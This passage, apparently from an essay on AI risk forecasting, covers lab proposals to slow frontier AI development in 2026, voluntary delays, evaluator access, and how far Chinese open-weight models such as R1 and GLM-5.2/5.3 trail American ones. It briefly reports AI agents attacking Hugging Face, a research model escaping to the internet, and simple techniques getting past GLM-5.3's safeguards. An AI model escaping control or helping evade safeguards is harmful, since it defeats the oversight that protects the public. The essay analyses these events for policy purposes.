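Amodei made a more specific proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

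His plan has three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

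Amodei thinks slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the alignment problems of powerful systems. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to the view of the middle forecaster in the earlier model of required delay and slack, for whom a modest delay makes a large difference.

Rivals of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei supported his call for the AI industry to slow down. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman agreed, promised to admit evaluators too, and acknowledged that a greater focus on safety would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also supported it, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry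 To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Companies also kept releasing models. NDTV counted at least 10 to 12 new or updated models and variants from the major American developers in September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting Amodei set the pace. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so Karpf wanted regulation that didn't depend on trusting it.

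On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors might discover that a company is ignoring its own safety rules, but the accord sets no limit on how fast companies may develop AI.

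On 22 November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to exceed a shared level of capability until they can monitor their models better. One possible measure of capability is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, the average error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, where lower is better. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones.

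This measure would be hard to turn into a rule, according to Exame, because companies use different data and can make a model more capable after its initial training without changing the score. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. He announced no agreement with other companies, and a ceiling that only OpenAI followed would have the same weakness as Anthropic's old pledge.

### A delay without an incident

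On 30 November, Anthropic made its clearest claim to have slowed down voluntarily, when Amodei announced that it had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, from November to January. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment hadn't improved enough by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

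According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times reports that staff found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged they would make up part of the lost time.

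*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay could use up half of it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, despite Hassabis's support for pacing. Those releases came before Amodei's announcement, so they don't show how Google responded to it. In Gan's model, however, rivals slow down only modestly when one company holds back.

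Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research can begin at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend. His proposal would also let regulators block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

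In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks the voluntary wait is absurdly short. He had previously compared AI companies to a driver approaching the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 km/h, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. He now thinks a proposal to slow to 85 km/h would have been a more accurate comparison.

Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that recursive self-improvement will need six more model generations to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. By this arithmetic, Anthropic's own rule provides only a fraction of the time its chief executive considers useful, and he is asking the government to require the rest.

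Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin. The blog accepts that the company probably postponed something, because Anthropic's share-sale filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. But Anthropic still decides when the safety work is finished.

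Independent evaluators could help with this. METR began assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices after an agreement in October. In November, it reported that AI assistance had nearly doubled how fast the company's models were improving. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the companies for letting evaluators in but says they haven't provided the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

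The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay. Amodei thinks visible caution can help a company compete. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. If he is right, the competitive benefits of caution offset part of the alignment tax.

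### Did the companies have slack?

Anthropic's longest known delay was for Mythos, a model it held back from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei later estimated the company lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The delay began the same month Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic weakened its written commitments just as it was doing roughly what a stronger commitment would have required, so a company's policy can be a poor guide to its conduct.

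| Action | Trigger | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | No known incident | About four months | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account |
| OpenAI pauses some training in August | Agents attack Hugging Face | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Not known |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Announced a month after it disclosed its own security incidents | Several weeks | Not known |
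| OpenAI pauses frontier training in September | A research model reaches the internet | 11 days | 11 days of frontier training and internal use |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | No new date known | A planned October launch |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Up to six weeks of lead, less whatever smaller projects recover |

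OpenAI's two training pauses show mainly that it reacts to failures it can't ignore. They are weak evidence of how it would respond to a fault that only a slow and expensive test could reveal.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of slack. It resembles the previous section's hypothetical case, in which a company holds back a popular model after an internal test. But OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny for the earlier escapes, and a company that had attracted no attention might have released the model. Mythos and the postponed pretraining are stronger evidence because no public failure forced Anthropic to act, but this evidence relies heavily on Anthropic's own account.

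Even if every account is accurate, these cases show only the minimum delay that companies would accept for safety work. OpenAI restarted training after 11 days because it considered the repairs sufficient. It might have waited three months if the repairs had taken that long, or it might have stopped waiting after three weeks. Finding a company's limit would require a case in which it went ahead while admitting that its safety work was unfinished. OpenAI came close to this in September, when Pachocki published his warning about maximum speed three days after the release of GPT-6 Astra.

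Most of this evidence is also about two companies whose leaders have publicly called for a slower pace. We can infer little from it about the developer least willing to slow down, which may be a company that shares Musk's view of research or one that never joined the discussion.

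## Chinese open-weight releases and what they changed

Opponents of limits on American AI companies often argue that China would not wait, so Chinese developers are the usual candidates for the least patient competitor. Several of them have published open-weight models that come close to the best American ones. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and a series of releases in the summer of 2026 attracted most of the attention.

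### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. On 20 January 2025 it published R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, considered R1 comparable in mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning to o1, which OpenAI had first previewed only four months before R1's release. R1 scored 9.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the best result of any publicly available system at the time.

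The reported cost surprised people even more. DeepSeek said it spent about $6 million on the computing power to train V3, the model it built R1 from. On 27 January Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its market value, or about $600 billion, according to Platformer's *Four big reasons to worry about DeepSeek*. But the $6 million left out the engineers' salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the further training that produced R1. DeepSeek may also have trained its model on answers from OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation.

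The Center for AI Safety pointed out that adding reasoning to V3 was fairly straightforward once OpenAI had shown with o1 that the approach worked. R1 was therefore good evidence that a competent follower could copy an American advance quickly and cheaply, but much weaker evidence that a Chinese company could have made the advance first.

Platformer noted that DeepSeek had told the public nothing about how it approached safety. DeepSeek blocked subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive on its website, but people who ran R1 on their own computers found that it discussed them freely. A company that can't enforce its country's censorship rules on copies of its model running on other people's computers will have the same trouble enforcing safeguards against cyberattacks.

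### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Within a week, Axios's *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described the model as able to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at long autonomous tasks. It cost roughly half as much to run as Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had illegally distilled both American models. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios's questions.

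Government testers found a larger gap than the early praise suggested. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. That put GLM-5.2 about six months behind. Anyone who changed their mind about the race in the first week was therefore probably reacting to exaggerated claims.

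GLM-5.2's safeguards were weak. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave the model tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI also found that the model would help develop ways to break into computers and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick with cleverly worded prompts than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. This resistance matters less than it would in a closed model, because someone who hosts the model can get around its safeguards without such prompts.

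Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights at the end of the month. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to test K3 the same way it had tested GLM-5.2.

In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained in controlled environments specifically to find security vulnerabilities. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It scored below both on a test of turning vulnerabilities into working attacks. Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners, then published the weights after they had evaluated the model for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

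Z.ai's two-week delay was as long as OpenAI's pause in some of its training that same month. Z.ai evidently had some slack, and it used the time to work on a danger it had recognised itself. But the delay doesn't seem to have produced a safe release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open models are dangerous. CAISI, which has no product to sell, had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but that finding concerns the model's ability, not its safeguards.

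### Six ways a release can change an estimate

A new open-weight model can change someone's catastrophe estimate by several routes:

1. The American lead may turn out to be shorter than people thought, which limits how long American companies can wait.
2. American companies may respond by launching sooner or testing less.
3. More developers can build powerful systems by starting from the published weights, and some of them may have little slack.
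4. Criminals or hostile governments can misuse the weights.
5. The model's abilities may suggest that very powerful AI will arrive sooner.
6. Researchers may learn something about alignment itself, for example by studying the weights and finding out whether a training method gave the model the goals its developers intended.

A forecaster can learn how hard alignment is only from the sixth kind of evidence. The first three routes change the forecaster's view of how much slack there is. Misuse is a danger even if alignment is solved. Earlier arrival leaves less time for alignment research and regulation, but it doesn't make the research harder.

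Some of these routes can also lower an estimate. Alignment researchers outside the big companies can study an open-weight model in ways they can't study a closed one, and AISI's researchers do. A damaging but limited cyberattack with such a model might frighten governments into regulating AI before anything worse happens. In Gan's model, companies that publish all their capability research at once have no reason to race, although an open-weight release falls short of that.

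A shorter lead does not always reduce the time a company spends on safety. A company willing to spend six months on safety can still do so after learning that its lead is nine months rather than the two years it had assumed.

Competition also depends on who published the model. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, argued that an American university laboratory with old chips and good engineers could have produced R1, and that people were overreacting because it came from China. If such a laboratory had published it, forecasters would have learned as much about the cost of building reasoning models and criminals could have downloaded the same weights, but American politicians probably would not have talked about a race they had to win. Nobody can measure directly how much R1's Chinese origin mattered, because the American release never happened.

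Forecasters should also respond only to what they didn't already expect. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, pointed out that the cost of GPT-4's level of ability had fallen a thousandfold in the 18 months before R1. Platformer thought AI companies had largely assumed that open developers would copy their methods and that costs would collapse. Google had released a cheap reasoning model a few days earlier, and hardly anyone noticed. If the drop in costs was already expected, the investors who sold Nvidia's shares may have learned more from R1 than professional AI risk forecasters did.

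### What people said after R1

Opinion changed most clearly about the size of the American lead. *The Game Board has been Flipped*, an essay from 28 January 2025, said the US had been widely thought to be about two years ahead of China. It now put the gap at roughly 3 to 12 months, though it warned that American companies keep their best systems private. It questioned any plan in which the US would use a large lead to slow down and work on safety. It also suggested that an international agreement had probably become far more important, but left open whether R1 had made one more or less likely.

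Amodei drew a different conclusion in an essay that month on DeepSeek and US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. He argued that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the existing trend, and that the controls mattered even more because they could keep China from getting the millions of chips it would need to catch up. His main concern was military power, but a longer American lead would also give companies such as his more time to work on safety, if they chose to use it that way.

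Sam Altman called R1 impressive, said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor", and added that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Because Altman decides OpenAI's release dates, his statement is the most direct evidence that R1 made an American company hurry.

It is harder to say which releases he meant. The Center for AI Safety described o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released on 31 January, as OpenAI's response to R1. However, OpenAI had announced in December that it planned to release o3-mini around the end of January, so R1 probably didn't change the date by much. A few days later OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, without a system card, which is a company's report on its safety tests. The Center for AI Safety thought this broke OpenAI's voluntary commitment to publish such a report with every significant new release.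 OpenAI published the card later in February. The tool might have come out before its card because OpenAI was rushing or because it was disorganised, and only its staff could say which.

The American government's reaction was also about speed. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" and said American industry had to be "laser-focused on competing to win". David Sacks, his adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI. He argued that the order had held American companies back without regard to whether China would restrict its own. Trump had cancelled the order before the panic over R1 began, so R1 was a new justification for the decision rather than its cause.

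Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told The Guardian that DeepSeek's R1 would mean a closer race and that this is usually bad for safety. Platformer argued that the belief in a race with China would make AI less safe, because opponents of regulation could use it to persuade American companies to spend less on precautions. This could happen even if China were much further behind than people thought.

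On 27 January Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, announced that he had left the company and called the race to build artificial general intelligence a very risky gamble. He wrote that no company had a solution to alignment and that the faster they raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time. He had left in November, before R1 existed, so the model can't be why he left, though newspapers reported his statement alongside the news about DeepSeek. Like Jacob Coxon's warning when he left Anthropic, Adler's argument combines a claim about the technology with a claim about the race.

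The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had long believed that alignment would be very hard, and R1 gave him no new reason to think so. He was alarmed instead that Americans might decide they could no longer prioritize safety, and so lose even if alignment would have been fairly easy. Platformer reported that he was also scornful of people who wanted to make superhuman AI freely available to everyone.

His first worry implies that he gives some probability to the easier cases, like the middle forecaster in the earlier model, because otherwise a faster race could hardly make matters worse.

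Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more concerned with the number of developers. "DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed," he wrote. DeepSeek had published the weights and explained most of its method, and *The Game Board has been Flipped* predicted that anyone with a good base model could turn it into a reasoning model for very little extra money. Having more developers makes it more likely that one of them is careless. But most of those who could adapt R1 in 2025 could not afford to train the next generation of models, and the simple model of delay and slack includes only developers that can build a system capable of causing a catastrophe.

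The Center for AI Safety compared R1 with Google's Gemini on misuse. Google had found state-backed hackers from more than 20 countries using Gemini, mostly for research, fake job applications and similar tasks. Some of them tried publicly available tricks for getting past its safeguards and failed, and Google closed their accounts. DeepSeek could not similarly cut off someone who had downloaded R1.

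People disagreed about whether R1 brought powerful AI closer. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, thought the response to R1 was overblown, but confirmed that DeepSeek had independently found some of the ideas behind o1. Anyone who concluded from this that no rare insight is needed could reasonably expect faster progress. A commenter on *The Game Board has been Flipped* thought the opposite, and compared AI to a drug industry in which companies could copy one another's products. Investors in such an industry might hesitate to fund the next discovery.

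None of these people claimed that R1 showed alignment to be easier or harder than they had thought. Platformer stressed that the most important problems in AI safety remained unsolved, but this was also true before DeepSeek published anything.

### What people said in 2026

Reactions to GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were mostly about misuse. A few days after GLM-5.2 came out, leaders from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was only months away from making cyber threats dramatically worse. Axios reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

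Unequal restraint also caused some concern. By August, according to Axios, Chinese companies were "forging ahead" with models tuned for cyber tasks while some American companies slowed their releases over security risks. Anthropic had at first given its Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. According to Fasano and colleagues, the limited release was meant to give defenders a head start before attackers had a similar model. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they listed GLM-5.3 among the models that could build a complete cyberattack without human help.

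Anthropic's caution gave defenders months to repair software before GLM-5.3 appeared, and every vulnerability they fixed stayed fixed afterward. A delay for alignment work would be different. If Anthropic spent five months making its own system safe and Z.ai then published an unsafe equivalent, Anthropic's work would protect other people only if Z.ai could and did copy it, or if Anthropic's system could help defend against Z.ai's.

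SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 did not refuse to help hackers mainly shows what Z.ai chose to do, not how hard it is to train a model to refuse. American companies have trained models to refuse many such requests, and the experiments on s1.1-32B showed that a developer can do so in minutes, though this made the model's reasoning somewhat worse. The harder technical problem is to build refusals that survive retraining by strangers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse this kind of training. Until somebody solves this problem, a developer can prevent misuse of a dangerous model's weights only by not publishing them.

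### Estimates before and after

Measuring how much either episode changed catastrophe estimates would require the same people's estimates from shortly before and after, with their reasons. In their reactions to R1, Adler, Altman, Bengio and the others said what worried or excited them, but none said that DeepSeek had changed their estimate from one number to another.

The large surveys were poorly timed for measuring how Chinese open-weight releases affected catastrophe estimates. AI Impacts' median rose from 5% to 10%, but R1 can't have caused the rise because the later answers were collected in December 2024, a month before its release. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in May and June 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in the middle of that period, so some experts may have answered before it and others after.

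On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence was around 2040 until early 2023. It then fell to about 2033, and by 28 January 2025 it was about 2030. *The Game Board has been Flipped* reports that it hadn't moved dramatically in the preceding months. DeepSeek's R1 had been out for only eight days by then, so slower forecasters had had little time to respond, but most of the ten-year fall happened before its release. The same essay mentions that AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra had brought forward her median date for the automation of nearly all remote work by more than five years since 2023, but it doesn't attribute this to DeepSeek.

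These figures are estimates of when a technology will arrive, not of how likely a disaster is. Two people who both moved their date from 2033 to 2030 could have changed their catastrophe estimates by very different amounts, depending on what they thought researchers and governments would have done with the extra three years.

Even if someone had estimated the risk of catastrophe just before and just after R1's release, a change in their estimate would be hard to interpret without their reasons. Someone who raised their estimate in the week after the release might have expected American companies to cut their safety tests short, or terrorists to download the weights.

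The public alarm over R1 also does not show that p(doom) estimates rose in general, because people who thought R1 changed nothing had less reason to write about it.

### How far behind the open models are

Claims about the lead are easier to check. In 2026, AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on two kinds of cyber test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a group of simulated computer networks that the models had to attack from start to finish. The attack on the main network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

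AISI and CAISI both expressed the results by naming an older closed model with about the same ability.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
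| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated networks | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the simulated networks falls outside the newer range, because it did worse than a model seven months older that was not the best of its time. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than separate tasks. On the main network, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

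Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tracks the gap across many kinds of task. It put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months in the period up to October 2025 and about four months since January 2026. The general gap therefore stayed roughly the same or widened slightly, while the gap in cyber ability narrowed. A forecaster worried mainly about hackers could reasonably have become more concerned in the summer of 2026, but these figures give little reason to think the overall American lead was collapsing.

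All of these figures lie within the 3 to 12 months that *The Game Board has been Flipped* proposed in January 2025, so anyone who accepted that range then had already allowed for a model like GLM-5.2. People who still believed in a two-year lead in June 2026 needed to revise their estimate substantially, but the evidence for doing so had been available since R1.

The gap between release dates is an imperfect measure of American companies' lead. They may have much better models that they haven't released, so their true lead could be longer. The gap can also appear to shrink when American companies become more cautious about releasing models, even if no Chinese company has become faster. For example, Anthropic had Mythos in February 2026 but kept it from general release until June. If a Chinese company had published an equal model in August, it would have been two months behind Mythos's public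 release but six months behind when Anthropic first had the model.

A company whose model matches an American one on tests may still be unable to keep progressing on its own. If Z.ai distilled GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, as Graphistry's researchers suspect, its progress depends partly on having American models to copy.

The difference in price may put more pressure on American companies than the difference in ability. AISI compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and the real cost of running the models may differ. But customers have a good reason to switch if they can get the abilities of six months ago for a fraction of the price. An American company that loses those customers has less money to cover a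 delay, so a cheaper rival can reduce the company's slack without getting any closer to the frontier.

### Whether China is in the same race

A gap of a few months shows that Chinese companies are close behind, but it doesn't show what they are trying to build or whether they would overtake an American company that stopped. DeepSeek describes its mission as unravelling "the mystery of AGI with curiosity". Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said before R1 came out that the company would not switch to closed models, because building a strong technical ecosystem came first. Together, these statements suggest that DeepSeek wants to build very advanced AI and give it away. But a company might also say these things to attract talented engineers, and might change its policy later, as OpenAI did.

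DeepSeek's aims may differ from the Chinese government's. Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI industry at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told The Washington Post that DeepSeek was not the "chosen one" among Chinese start-ups and that its success had largely surprised the government. This is evidence against the idea that R1 was part of a national plan to build superintelligence first. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because the government will presumably pay more attention after being surprised.

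*The Game Board has been Flipped* leaves open whether China is about to overtake the US or would remain a fast follower even if the US slowed down. It expresses doubt that anyone will ever know this well enough to convince politicians that slowing down is safe.

The amount of slack depends on how much Chinese companies rely on copying American models. Suppose China is six months behind. If Chinese companies kept their present speed during an American pause, they would catch up in six months. If their speed halved once they had nothing new to copy, they would need twelve months. The AI Futures Project's guess that China would need about a year fits this second case, but it also fits a case in which China keeps its speed but starts a year behind the best unreleased American models.

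A shortage of chips could slow Chinese companies further. DeepSeek named computing power as a constraint. Even with a good model, a Chinese company with too few chips couldn't run as many copies of it as an American company could, so it would get less help with research from its own AI systems. According to Platformer, the American export controls were still too recent in January 2025 to be called a failure.

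American companies may have more room to slow down than their leaders believe. Relying on this would be risky, because a company that paused in the belief that China was only following, and was wrong, would find out after losing its lead. But the best measurements put the nearest Chinese rival four to seven months behind, so competition with China does not explain a company's refusal to pause for even a month. Competition with other American companies, which are often closer, may explain it better.

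### Openness and control in Beijing

The Chinese government has reasons both to encourage open-weight models and to restrict them. Free models win users abroad and make foreign companies dependent on Chinese technology. Beijing's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 endorsed international open-source communities, along with testing and other safety measures. But open weights also give China's adversaries the same technology, and Chinese citizens who run a model themselves can have conversations the authorities want to prevent.

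In January 2025 Platformer predicted that the Chinese government would eventually respond to companies giving powerful AI to everyone. Z.ai was still publishing the weights of its models in August 2026, so Beijing had evidently not forbidden it. But Beijing might not allow the release of a model that it considered a danger to China. It cares about control, which gives it its own reasons to fear a system that nobody controls, and it could stop Chinese open-weight releases much more easily than an American president could.

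Such a decision would reduce misuse and deny other developers a free starting point. But Chinese companies could keep training closed models at the same speed, so the American lead would not grow, and outsiders would find it harder to measure.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump has treated the competition with China as a reason to go faster. His January 2025 executive order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and he again refused to slow down in September 2026 after Amodei's appeal. But on 25 September, his administration announced a dialogue with China about advanced AI.

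A dialogue does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, but it could still affect the race if each government learned that the other was less determined to win than it had feared. In Carlsmith's scenario, two countries race only when each expects the other to. For someone who thinks alignment will take several years, even a small increase in the chance of a binding agreement could matter more than whether Chinese models are four months behind or seven, because neither lead would give American companies enough time to solve it.

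Open-weight models would make any agreement harder to enforce. Governments could stop their companies from training more powerful models, but they couldn't recall the copies of R1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. Anyone who wanted to break the rules could train one of these further, which would take far less computing power than starting from scratch. MIRI's draft treaty therefore allows less computation for further training of existing models than for training new ones. Each stronger model that a company releases before a treaty takes effect reduces the further training needed to build a dangerous system, bringing it closer to the amount that a small, hidden group of chips could do.
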